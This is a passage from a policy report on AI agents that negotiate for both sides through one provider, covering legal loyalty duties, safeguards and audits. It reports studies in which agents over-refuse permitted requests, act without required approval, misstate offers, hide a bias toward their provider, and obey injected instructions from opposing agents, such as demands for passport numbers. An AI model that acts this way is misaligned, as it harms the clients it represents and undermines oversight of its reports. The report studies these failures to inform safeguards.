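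Aldridge also warns that agents running the same model may share their errors. Unlike random errors, shared ones would not cancel out over many sales. They would appear as a small, steady bias toward one side, much like deliberate favoritism.

### Reading a buyer's limit from its behavior

An agent can reveal its principal's price limit without stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones for imaginary customers whose limits were $50, $100, $150, $200, $300 or $500. Some agents received only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who flies a lot and wants reliable noise cancellation. Others received the dollar limit, with strict orders to keep it secret. Each agent had up to four exchanges with a seller's agent, and then another AI estimated the customer's limit from the conversation.

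Each extra $100 in the customer's limit raised the estimate by about $100 when the buyer's agent had a description of the customer, but by only about $21 when it had a secret dollar figure. The average error was $48 with the descriptions and $92 with the secret figures. After Alavi and Nozari removed jobs, possessions and other personal details from the conversations, an extra $100 still raised the estimate by $93, so the information seems to come from how the agent shops. An agent for a student brings up a $40 difference between two models, while an agent for someone wealthier asks about sound quality. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence, meaning the agent acts like the person described to it.

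An information barrier would not stop the seller's agent from making this guess, because the agent still takes part in the conversation. A provider that serves both sides could also train a model to guess better, using its many past conversations and the buyers' descriptions attached to them. No one trained such a model in this experiment, and a seller's agent from a different company could make the same guess.

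The results probably overstate how well the method would work on real people. Alavi and Nozari wrote each description to suggest a particular limit, so the AI that read the conversations only had to recognize the type of person. A real consultant might be saving for a house and refuse to spend more than $80. The experiment also didn't test whether a seller could use the estimate to get a higher price.

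Their other result suggests giving an agent a number and telling it to keep that number secret, but this works only if the agent obeys. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open models, whose weights anyone can download, against a scripted opponent that offered exactly the agent's limit once the agent revealed it. Depending on the model, agents revealed their limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. A simple rule-based agent normally won 70% of the gain available to it, but won nothing after Liu added one sentence that gave away its limit.

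A scripted opponent is useful because its skill never varies, so differences in the results come from the agent being tested. It also exploits every slip, which Liu notes current AI opponents often fail to do, so real losses would probably be smaller. When the scripted opponent hid an instruction in its message, such as an order to hand over a passport number, the models complied between 5% and 57% of the time. 凤凰网 reports that in a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, one agent also used a planted instruction to try to make the other reveal private information.

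### A provider with money at stake

None of these experiments gave the provider a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic took no share of the sales in its office market, and the companies whose models the academics tested had nothing to gain from any particular price. The results show that differences in the agents' abilities and habits can produce very unequal deals even without favoritism. The experiments did not test whether a provider that earns more from one side would make deals more unequal. The closest evidence comes from models that recommended a sponsored flight, but they were giving advice, not bargaining with another agent.

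The missing experiment would not be hard to run. The same model could bargain for both sides of the bicycle sale hundreds of times. Its instructions would mention a flat fee for the provider in some runs, a fee of 5% of the price in others, and in others that the seller was an important customer. Liang and Xu ran 240 negotiations for each pairing. Judging by the variation in their results, 240 runs per group would usually be enough to detect a shift of about five percentage points in the buyer's share, or $2 on the bicycle.

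Researchers could also run the experiment on a larger scale in Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, which Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2025. Alavi and Nozari describe the marketplace as an open-source environment for studying how agents search and trade. A buyer's agent there could turn to other sellers, so the experiment could also test whether a provider that earns nothing from outside sales keeps its clients from walking away.

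Such an experiment would show how a model responds when its instructions mention the provider's income. A real provider could favor its own income without mentioning it, by training that preference into the model or by making one agent slightly less patient than the other. Researchers who write their own instructions would never see either change.

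## Proposals for a legal duty of loyalty, and a test of it

A law could forbid providers from tilting their agents in this way, even if outsiders would struggle to detect it. Three recent proposals would create a duty of loyalty for AI agents: a US Senate bill, the Stanford brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues, and a model contract from another Stanford project. All three mostly assume a provider with one client, so what they would require of a provider that serves both sides depends on the details of each proposal.

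### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act for comment on June 29, 2026, and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. The Congressional Record lists no co-sponsors. The bill was with the Senate Commerce Committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed it later that month. Like the AMERICA Act, it will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes. The firm's account of the introduced bill matches the June draft on all the main points.

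The U.S. Senate's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers custodial user agents, its term for software that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform for them, within limits the user sets and can revoke. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The bill requires the agent to act with the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep a record of its actions that the user can ask to see. The agent may not cause the user foreseeable harm or benefit itself at the user's expense. It may use the user's data only to carry out the task, never for advertising, profiling or another commercial purpose.

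Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, before their agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could revoke the registration of a provider whose agents broke the rules. It could also recognize independent certifiers, and a certified agent would count as compliant until someone proved otherwise. In setting a fine, the FTC would treat each affected user as a separate violation. If a provider overcharged 100,000 bicycle buyers by $3 each, hardly any would sue, but the FTC could count 100,000 violations.

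Large platforms would have to give outside agents access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents equivalent access. It could charge for unusually heavy traffic and reject an agent that failed its security standards, but the agent's provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. When one company's agents serve both sides of a deal, this access may be more useful to the buyer than the duties. If an Amazon agent advises the seller, for example, a shopper could use an independent agent instead of Amazon's.

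### When the agent's provider also serves the seller

The draft contains no rule about a provider that serves both sides, so only its general duties apply to the bicycle sale. Of these, the restrictions on data help most. The buyer's agent could not tell the seller's agent about the buyer's $120 limit, because the purchase doesn't require it. But the draft protects only information that someone could reasonably link to a specific person. A provider might argue that it could strip the names from the records of 10,000 negotiations and use those records to teach its sellers' agents what buyers usually pay.

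The ban on self-dealing has a larger gap. It covers conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but software earns nothing, so a court would first have to treat the provider's income as the agent's benefit. If it did, a provider that took a 5% cut and raised the price from $100 to $110 would probably be in breach. If the provider charged a flat fee, the extra $10 would go to the seller, and the buyer would have to rely on the bans on foreseeable harm and on defying the user's reasonable expectations. The provider could reply that a buyer willing to pay $120 was still $10 better off.

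The draft does not define "user", so it is also unclear whether the seller has any rights. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) refers to individuals, while his July summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), says that customers, "whether they be individuals or businesses", need real choices. If the duties protect only the buyer, a provider could obey the law by favoring buyers in every deal.

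Users could not waive any of these duties, even by the informed consent that lets human brokers act for both sides, so if a court decided that serving both sides broke the duties, no warning or agreement could make it lawful. If the court found no breach, it would be unclear whether the provider had to tell either client about the other. The FTC could fill this gap because it would be allowed to write special terms for particular kinds of commerce and for platforms' own agents. The only such term the draft mentions for platforms' agents is equal access for their competitors.

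Warner's staff do not seem to object to payments from sellers as such. Their June explanation suggests that a provider could earn money from affiliate links, where sellers pay for referrals that lead to sales, so long as the agent doesn't put its own interests above the consumer's.

### The case for the bill, and Goodman's doubts

In its June announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), Warner's office warned that dominant platforms could shut out competing agents or steer users toward their own products. His July summary adds that software with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must act much like a trustee, and that open access would let startups compete with the largest companies.

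Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the idea with some history in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). US regulators ruled in 1968 that telephone monopolies had to let customers attach their own devices to the network, and later rules let customers keep their numbers when they changed companies. Both changes helped competition. Europe's recent attempts to make Apple and Meta open their systems have gone less smoothly.

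Goodman doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent was loyal. A useful record would show what the agent did and why, but she notes that AI systems can't yet reliably explain their own reasoning. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. These problems are serious when judging a single deal but matter less over thousands of deals, where a log of offers and prices could show that agents consistently favored one side. The draft requires a record of actions but gives each user only their own, so the FTC would have to collect many users' records to see such a pattern.

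Goodman also points out that an agent may not know what its user wants. Suppose an agent buys a bicycle for $110 from a shop that delivers tomorrow, when another shop would deliver the same one next week for $95. The agent may have guessed that the buyer was in a hurry, or its provider may earn more from the first shop. She expects such honest mistakes to be hard to tell apart from favoritism.

Goodman's remaining worry is the FTC's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A registry lets the FTC decide which companies may offer agents at all, and she thinks the draft may assume more independence than the agency now has. A president could, for example, press the FTC to delay a critic's registration. She doesn't think the technical gaps are fatal, since a legal requirement can push companies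 to develop better audits.

### Making developers and deployers fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make an agent's developer and its deployer fiduciaries. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. They see some value in disclosing conflicts of interest, but disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to judge it and an alternative to switch to. Someone who hands a task to an agent may never see the options it rejected. The agent may also accept a website's terms on their behalf, including any disclosure in them.

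Written warnings seem to have reduced the harm from dual agency in home sales, but did little to weaken a persuasive chatbot's influence on people choosing a book.

Under the brief's proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent. They could not steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. The agent would have to ask the user before taking some high-stakes actions, such as financial ones. The duty would apply only when an agent the company controls acts with authority the user has delegated. It would start in fields such as health care and finance, so it would not cover a bicycle sale at first.

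The brief does not discuss a provider with clients on both sides of a deal. Its closest example is a lawyer who uses one client's information to help another. That lawyer is disloyal even if the first client loses nothing.

Suppose two rival bicycle shops, Ash and Birch, run their agents on one developer's model. A shopper asks Ash's agent to choose and order a commuter bicycle. Ash sells one for $110 that Birch sells for $95. Because the shopper has delegated the purchase, Ash would owe her loyalty even though it is also the seller, and ordering the $110 bicycle without mentioning Birch's lower price would probably count as steering. Ash could avoid the duty by letting its agent answer questions but leaving the shopper to place the order.

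The developer's position is more awkward. Ash might secretly instruct the agent never to mention competitors. The developer didn't write that instruction, but it trained the model to follow such instructions. Most of the models in the sponsored-flight experiment promoted the expensive flight when a company suggested it. If the developer owed the shopper full loyalty, it would have to train its model to disobey Ash, even though Ash pays to use the model.

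Suppose both shops also let their agents haggle, and each tells its agent not to sell below $80. The brief is mainly about consumers, but a shop that hands over its pricing depends on the developer much as a consumer does. The developer cannot win the same shopper for both shops, but it can keep Ash's $80 limit from Birch's agent and give both shops the model they paid for. It can also refrain from training on either shop's negotiations without permission, and it could do all this for a thousand competing shops at once.

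| What hurts Ash | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Ash told its agent to settle quickly | Ash |
| The model tends to concede when it sells | the developer |
| Birch's agent can read Ash's stored negotiations | whoever runs the storage |
| A new version of the model bargains worse than the old one | the developer, or Ash if it tests each version |

This supports the brief's view that both companies should owe a duty, though for different things. If only deployers owed one, a developer could train its next model on clients' price limits without breaching it. If only developers owed one, a shop could write disloyal instructions for an agent its customers rely on. Courts can divide responsibility sensibly using the brief's phrase "under its control" if they apply it to each decision. If they apply it to the agent as a whole, the developer will blame the shop's instructions and the shop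 will blame the developer's training.

The brief's rules don't solve the problem in the second row of the table. They cover commercial relationships, steering, data and consent, but not a model's tendencies, such as Qwen3-Max's tendency to bargain weakly as a seller. A developer that knew its model gave buyers most of the gain might not have to tell the shops that used it to sell. Loyalty to the shops also doesn't protect the shopper. If both shops' agents hold out for $119, each has served its shop well, and the shopper would need antitrust law.

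### Loyalty by contract

Loyal Agents, a project that Stanford runs with the product-testing organization Consumer Reports, has tried an approach that needs no new law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) first reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, as of April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty. Through accuracy warnings and limits on the company's liability, they made users bear the risk of relying on the AI, generally even on premium plans. OpenAI's agreement for business customers goes further and states that the parties are not each other's agents. Consumer Reports' own user agreement also denies any fiduciary relationship.

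Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, commonly agree to act as the firm's agent for limited purposes and to keep its data confidential. They do so because of attorney-client privilege, which means a court can't force a lawyer or client to reveal what they said to each other. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended this protection to an accountant who was helping a lawyer give legal advice. Greenwood concludes that AI companies could accept similar duties and have chosen not to.

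He proposes that the company offering an agent write specific duties into its contract that someone can check against the agent's behavior. For example, the duty to "act loyally" becomes a promise that no seller's payment will influence a recommendation without disclosure. A separate file lists what the user has authorized, such as spending limits and approved shops. A company that builds an agent on a rented model can make these promises even if the model's developer makes none.

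A contract could also settle what happens when the provider serves both sides. The provider might promise both clients the same model, separate storage and a fee that doesn't depend on the price. But providers write these contracts, and they have less reason to give up a conflict of interest the more they gain from it. The promises also have to be in the agreement the user accepts. Greenwood warns that a company that only publishes them elsewhere is "performing, not contracting".

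### The 47-scenario test

To show that such duties are testable, Greenwood wrote 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small, old OpenAI model, a set of contractual duties and a list of authorizations, and recorded its reply to a request in each scenario. Seven simple programs checked the replies for specific behaviors, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase. GPT-4o, a larger model, then judged whether each whole reply matched a description of what a loyal agent should do.

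Of GPT-4o's replies, 33 of the 40 to consumers passed, as did all seven to businesses. Every failure was an unnecessary refusal. When asked to recommend a restaurant, the agent replied that it was authorized to deal only with approved sellers such as Apple and Amazon. It also declined to look up the value of a 2018 Honda Civic. Such refusals protect the provider from blame but don't help the user. Greenwood blames the cautious wording of the duties, which seems to have led the model to refuse when in doubt.

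The agent asked for confirmation, or had nothing to confirm, in all 47 scenarios. It also passed all three scenarios in which the program checking for conflicts of interest found one to assess. Three scenarios are too few to show much, because an agent that gave in to a commission 30% of the time would still pass all three about a third of the time. A single reply is also poor evidence, because it doesn't show whether a 3% commission changed which television the agent recommended. Testing that would require making the same request many times with the commission and without it.

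Only one scenario put a fiduciary on each side. The buyer's agent passed by proposing that both sides disclose conflicts of interest and follow the law. No opposing agent took part, and the scenario included no price limit to protect and no sign that the two agents shared a provider. The scoring also favors gentler bargaining than faithful representation requires. It rewards a narrow agreement on objective criteria, such as the prices of similar goods. If similar bicycles sell for $105, an agent could pass by accepting that price even if a tougher agent would have got the bicycle for $95.

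Greenwood acknowledges most of these limits. He chose the scenarios to test particular duties, so the pass rates do not predict how agents would behave in ordinary use. He has not measured how much the judge's scores vary from run to run, and he did not test long conversations or attempts to trick the agent. He presents the results as a baseline for a method that others can extend, and does not certify any agent as loyal.

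### Objections to a duty of loyalty

Some lawyers object that software cannot be a legal agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues agree, and add that software has no assets to pay damages, so they want Congress to place the duty on companies. Greenwood's contract also binds the company. The objection applies more strongly to the AI AGENT Act, because the June draft places its duties on the software. The draft requires the provider to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and expressly holds the provider responsible for a pattern of violations. It might be hard to hold anyone responsible for a single violation.

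Another objection is that existing consumer law is enough. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines call for endorsers to disclose payments that might affect their credibility. If a company advertised an agent as on the buyer's side and secretly took commissions from sellers, the FTC could probably call that deception. Greenwood's approach would make such cases easier because it gives the FTC a written promise to compare with the company's conduct.

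Existing law is weaker where the company has promised nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC's AI cases of 2024 were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer", rather than agents that served the wrong interests. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must also show that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. A provider that cost a buyer $3 could answer that a private seller gained the same $3, a defense that a duty of loyalty would rule out.

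The hardest objection to answer is that a strict duty would make useful services impossible. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act to strain companies that depend on targeted advertising and push them toward subscriptions or flat fees. The draft would also require people who run agents only for themselves to register as providers. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will have clients on both sides of almost every kind of deal, so a complete ban on conflicts would prevent it from offering agents.

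Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that the duty they propose is narrow, and that doctors and financial firms already manage duties to patients and clients alongside duties to shareholders. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about business models, but it doesn't help two neighbors who want one agent to find a fair price for a bicycle because neither enjoys haggling. The Restatement would let them agree to share a human agent, but their consent would not count under the June draft, so a cautious provider would probably refuse the job.

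## Which safeguards would work for general-purpose agents

A firm buying software usually wants its own agent, unlike the two neighbors, who would have been happy with one agent and a fair price. Suppose an architecture practice with 50 staff needs project-management software. It tells its AI agent that it will pay up to $120 per user a year, that its current contract ends in three weeks, and that the software must be easy to learn. The seller's agent is allowed to accept as little as $80 per user. Both agents come from the same provider, P. If the practice paid $104 per user instead of $100, it would spend an extra $200 a year, which is hard to notice and too little to sue over.

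### Separate data and memory

P can store the two clients' instructions, notes and past conversations separately, so that the program running the seller's agent has no key to the buyer's files. It can also log every attempt to open either client's files. This is the software version of a securities firm's information barrier. Separate storage would stop the seller's agent from reading the $120 limit in a shared store, and the log would show whether an employee had looked it up. An engineer can test the separation fairly easily by trying to open the buyer's files from the seller's side.

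A practice that didn't trust P's servers could run its agent on its own computers. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes this for insurance and business purchases. The design uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show a statement is true without revealing the figures behind it. But the practice would need a model small enough to run on its own machines, and the seller might have a stronger one.

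Even with separate storage, the buyer's and seller's agents can still share a model. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to any text. Two agents built on one model have identical weights, even if they run on different machines and remember different things. The seller's side could therefore rehearse with a copy of the buyer's agent. It could give the copy a limit of $100, then $110, then $120, and see which limit produced the same offers as the real agent. Anyone who rents P's model could try this, but P also knows the exact version and the hidden instructions.

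The agents would also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one dataset. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. This evidence comes from test questions, not bargaining, but a shared mistake could affect a negotiation too. If P's model wrongly estimates that similar software sells for $110, the buyer's agent may not push for a lower price.

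Finally, training on past deals can carry information from one client to another through the model's weights. Removing names and price limits from the transcripts may not be enough. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's preference by training on outputs that seem unrelated to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this can happen between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. These experiments transferred general preferences, so they don't show that a particular client's $120 limit would leak, but they are a reason to keep clients' negotiations out of training.

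### Keeping the limit secret while bargaining

The buyer's agent still has to talk to the seller's agent, and it may reveal the buyer's limit. SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the benchmark Liu built for *Faithful Delegates?*, contains 1,764 scenarios about refunds, bills, deposits and sales. An agent passes a scenario only if it reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A careful rule-based program passed 92% of the test scenarios, while the 17 language models passed between 6% and 75%. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty, so an agreement at a reasonable price is weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

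Most of the models revealed the limit more often than they exceeded it. Liu also took two models' messages and added a sentence disclosing the limit. In negotiations that still ended in a deal, the disclosure cost the client about 30% of the available gain, or about $12 per user if that gain were the $40 between the two software limits.

Instructions were of limited help when Liu tested several safeguards on one model. A checklist of legal duties made no significant difference, and stricter instructions reduced breaches mainly because the agent reached deals less often (26% instead of 59%). A program that blocked unauthorized deals stopped nearly all of them, but it did not check the agent's messages, so the disclosures continued.

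Those stricter instructions came from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tested 13 leading models. Nine failed their client in fewer than 20% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the client's reasonable requests, such as summarizing the client's notes. Li and Shi found that their instructions and training methods reduced either leaks or refusals only by increasing the other.

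In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had more success by training small models against an opponent that tried to reconstruct the client's secrets from each reply. The table shows the share of secret information that the opponent could recover, weighted by the severity of each secret.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to be loyal | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | not trained |
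| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | not trained |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |

The trained models also did their tasks better, so they weren't keeping secrets just by saying less. On Li and Shi's benchmark, the trained Qwen model refused legitimate requests in 11.1% of trials, down from 41.7%, and its leaks fell slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. The trade-off between leaks and refusals therefore doesn't seem inevitable, at least for a small model that performs poorly before training.

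*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) puts two filters around the model without changing the model itself. The first converts the other side's messages into fixed fields, which for the software purchase might be the price per user, the contract length and the notice period. A sales pitch or a hidden command has no field, so it never reaches the buyer's agent. The second makes private data less precise before the agent sees it, for example by replacing a home address with "the Paris area".

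The tests covered 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. With the filters, the success rate of privacy attacks against GPT-5 fell from 84% to 10%, and the success rate of manipulation attempts fell from 60% to 3%. The same model played both sides, as in the software purchase.

The filters would help the architecture practice less than these figures suggest. An agent normally needs to know the $120 limit to know when to walk away, so a filter can't simply remove it. The practice could keep the limit in a small program that only approves or rejects deals, and give the agent a target of $95. But an agent that asks the program about $125, $122 and $119 will soon learn the limit.

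The filters also can't catch a valid offer that mainly serves the seller. If the seller's agent proposes a premium plan that the practice doesn't need, the plan still fits the fields. This kind of manipulation made up about three-quarters of the attempts that still succeeded. And if P runs the filters, the practice has to trust P about them too.

An agent that sends only prices can still reveal its client's limit. A buyer that offers $100, then $112, then $117 probably has a limit near $120. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, trained programs to guess limits from such patterns in simulated negotiations. The programs came close 82–83% of the time, but 33–40% of the time after Rani added random variation to the offers. The variation also reduced the share of negotiations that succeeded from 97% to 90% and made negotiations take about 1.4 times as long. The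 82–83% figure is probably too high for real use because the simulated buyers always moved toward their exact limits, which made guessing easy. The 33–40% figure is probably too low because the programs had learned from offers without the variation.

### The same treatment for every counterpart

The US order bars Google Ads from favoring Google's exchange. A similar rule for P would require its buying agent to bargain with P's selling agents as it would with a rival's. To implement this, P would use the same model version and allow the same time for reasoning in every deal, and it would hide the name of the selling agent's provider from the buying agent. An inspector could search P's code and instructions for anything that depended on that name. This would catch an instruction to concede sooner to P's sellers, but not a preference that P had trained into the weights. Even with the name hidden,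 P's agents might recognize each other from their writing.

Experimental evidence is mixed on whether hiding the name would matter. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game in which they could keep points or put them into a shared pot. When told that the other player was a copy of themselves, models instructed to serve the common good tended to contribute less, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often contributed more if instructed to be selfish. The differences reached four points out of ten, but mostly fell below one point after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions.

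*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that a group label alone had a large effect only when the agent gave up nothing by being generous. This is reassuring for bargaining, where every dollar an agent concedes comes from its client. But the agents favored their own group after seeing its members favor one another, so an agent that remembers easy deals with P's sellers might expect more of them and offer easy terms in return.

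Agents can also favor their provider's products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much more often models chose their own provider's services when writing code. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the preference was 18.8 percentage points when it simply answered a request and 39.2 points when it worked as an agent. GPT-5.4 showed almost no preference when answering a request and a 6.9-point preference as an agent. If P also sold project-management software, a test of its model's advice could therefore miss a bias in its agent's purchases.

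Asking the agent for its reasons may not reveal the bias either. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that models can favor their own developer without mentioning it in their answers or written reasoning.

### A test that compares pairs of providers

Prices can reveal different treatment that code and explanations don't. Suppose an auditor gives agents from P and a rival provider, Q, the same software purchases to negotiate, and assigns the pairs at random. The average prices per user, which are invented, are:

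| | P's agent sells | Q's agent sells |
|---|---|---|
| P's agent buys | $104 | $97 |
| Q's agent buys | $101 | $98 |

P's agents may simply be good at selling, so the $6 difference between $104 and $98 should not be attributed to the shared provider without accounting for that. Buyers using Q pay $101 when P's agent sells and $98 when Q's does, a $3 increase. Buyers using P pay $97 when Q's agent sells, so the same increase would bring their price to $100 when P's agent sells. They pay $104, so the excess is 104 − 97 − 101 + 98 = $4.

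Individual prices vary, so the auditor needs many deals. If the standard deviation is $20 per deal and each pairing has *n* deals, the standard error of the excess is √(4 × 20²/*n*), or 40/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of $4 at the 5% significance level, $4 must be about 2.8 standard errors. That requires *n* = (2.8 × 40/4)² = 784 deals per pairing, or 3,136 in all. Detecting an excess of $2 would take four times as many.

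This is practical for simulated deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in all 25 pairings of buyer and seller, including each model with itself. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Reusing the listings keeps differences between products from affecting the comparison, so an auditor who did the same might need fewer than 784 deals per pairing.

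A $4 excess does not show which provider caused it, because the sum would be the same whether P's agents raised the price by $4 in deals among themselves or Q's agents did. Comparing both providers with a third, R, would help identify the source. If P shows a $4 excess when compared with R and Q shows none, P's deals are probably the unusual ones.

An excess also doesn't prove intent, because the two copies of P's model may be unusually susceptible to each other's arguments. Liang and Xu's results, converted to the $40 range here, imply an excess of about $2.20 for OpenAI's and Google's strongest models. Comparing either model with Alibaba's gives a negative excess, between $1.50 and $2.05 in the buyer's favor. Some of this may be chance, but none of these companies had a stake in the prices.

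Extra deals between related models, like those in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, can also produce an excess. Suppose 78 of every 100 deals between P's agents average $100, and the other 22 close at $118 where mixed pairs would have abandoned the negotiation. The overall average is then about $104, even though P's agents didn't raise the price of any deal that another pair would have made. The auditor should therefore count failed negotiations and ask whether each buyer had a better option elsewhere.

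An excess of zero does not prove loyalty. If P's buying agents paid every seller $5 too much, the top row might show $105 and $102 instead of $100 and $97. The excess would be zero in both cases, because the test cancels out anything P's agents do to all sellers alike. A provider that took commissions from every seller would have a reason to do this. P could also overcharge small buyers by $4 and give its largest customers a $4 discount. The overcharges and discounts would cancel out if the two groups made equal numbers of purchases. The auditor should therefore compare P's buying agents with other providers' and check the prices for each kind of client.

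### Consent and a record of the offers

Before the practice reveals its limit, P can tell it that the seller's agent is also P's, what P earns from the sale, and whether both sides use the same model. The buying software would then wait for the practice to agree. Only the practice needs this information, so P can keep it from the practice's agent and avoid giving the agent a reason to treat the seller differently.

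Disclosure helps only if it is complete. A general notice about possible conflicts would not reveal a secret instruction to favor certain sellers, like the one Riedl and Desai describe. Still, consent is more likely to work here than in advertising, because the practice, like a home buyer, is making a single decision.

Consent also depends on the agent asking for approval when it should and describing the offer correctly. In Liu's tests, models acted without the client's required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. In 27% of its negotiations, one model asked its client to approve an amount the other side had not offered, while the other models did this in at most 7%. When a client tightened its limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

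A record of the offers would reveal many of these errors. Bergemann and colleagues had their agents make binding offers through a separate software command, because a price mentioned in conversation might be an offer, a question or an example. P could do the same and send each side a signed copy of every offer as it was made. If the agent reported the seller's last price as $110 when it was $104, the practice could see the mistake without reading the whole conversation. Liu's checks on authority and price limits work similarly, using simple programs to compare the log with what the client authorized.

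The record should also include the other products the agent considered and why it rejected them. That would reveal a cheaper program that the agent found and ignored, but not one it never looked for. The stated reasons may also be wrong, as they can be when a model favors its own developer. Because the record may contain the $120 limit, the practice should keep the full version and give the seller only the offers.

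### Outside auditors

The practice buys project-management software perhaps once every few years, so someone else has to run the pairing test. An auditor could invent several hundred small firms and send them to P's ordinary product, without telling P which customers were fake. If P could recognize the fake firms, it could treat them better than real ones. The auditor would also need P's hidden instructions and fee agreements to find out why prices differed. P could change the model a week after the audit, so the auditor would have to repeat the test after each major update.

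Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop with the GliaNet Alliance on certifying loyal agents. Participants considered letting Consumer Reports lead the certification, founding a new professional association, or building a movement like the one behind B Corps, companies certified for their social and environmental conduct. They disagreed about whether a loyal agent must advance its client's interests or only avoid harming them.

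That difference would matter a great deal to the practice. An agent that pays $118 has stayed within the limit and arguably done no harm, though a better one might have paid $97. A pass mark alone could hide this, so an auditor should also publish the price differences. An auditor that P pays and can replace also has a reason to be lenient.

### Bringing another provider's agent

The practice could avoid the shared provider by using Q's agent. For this to work, the seller's system must accept outside agents and give them the same offers and response times as P's. In the pairing test, switching from P to Q would lower the practice's price from $104 to $101 per user. The option to switch is the most useful safeguard for a client that suspects favoritism but cannot prove it. It also gives P a reason to treat clients who might leave well.

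Switching providers does not guarantee a better deal. Q's agent may bargain badly, and in Liang and Xu's cross-provider tests, swapping which provider's agent was the seller shifted the split of the gain by 7 to 18 percentage points. Q may also have built its agent on P's model, in which case both sides would still be using the same weights.

Even separately trained models share some mistakes. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. So the practice should not treat agreement between P's and Q's agents as proof that $104 is a fair price.

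### What does not carry over from advertising

An advertising publisher could quickly collect thousands of comparable bids and test whether Google Ads favored AdX. Software contracts are much rarer and less alike. One might cover 50 users for a year, and another 400 users for three years with training and support. An auditor can make simulated deals identical, but may never find 784 good comparisons for each pairing among real contracts. A rule like the US order's ban on favoritism would therefore be harder to enforce using data from real transactions.

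The practice also asked for a program that is "easy to learn", which gives the agent much more freedom than a numerical goal would. If a buying tool bids $6 when $4.50 would have won, it has overpaid by a known amount. An agent looking for a program that is easy to learn might choose a $104 one over a $90 one because the first has better tutorials, or because P earns more from that seller. The practice could reduce this freedom by naming and ranking the features it needs before the agent starts, but it may not know what matters until it sees the products.

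Finally, a stockbroker's best execution is fairly easy to check against a market price, but the contract has no such price because software sellers often negotiate private discounts. P can't solve this by designing a perfectly neutral bargaining rule. Aldridge describes a 1983 proof by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which applies when each side keeps its limit private and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. In that situation, no rule can at once complete every worthwhile deal, give both sides a reason to report their limits honestly, let them refuse a bad deal, and work without an outside subsidy.

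Suppose P asked both sides for their limits and split the difference. If the practice honestly reported $120 and the seller $80, the price would be $100. But the practice could lower the price by claiming a limit of $95, and the seller could raise it by claiming $105. If both did so, P would find no possible deal, and the two sides would lose a sale worth a combined $40 per user to them.

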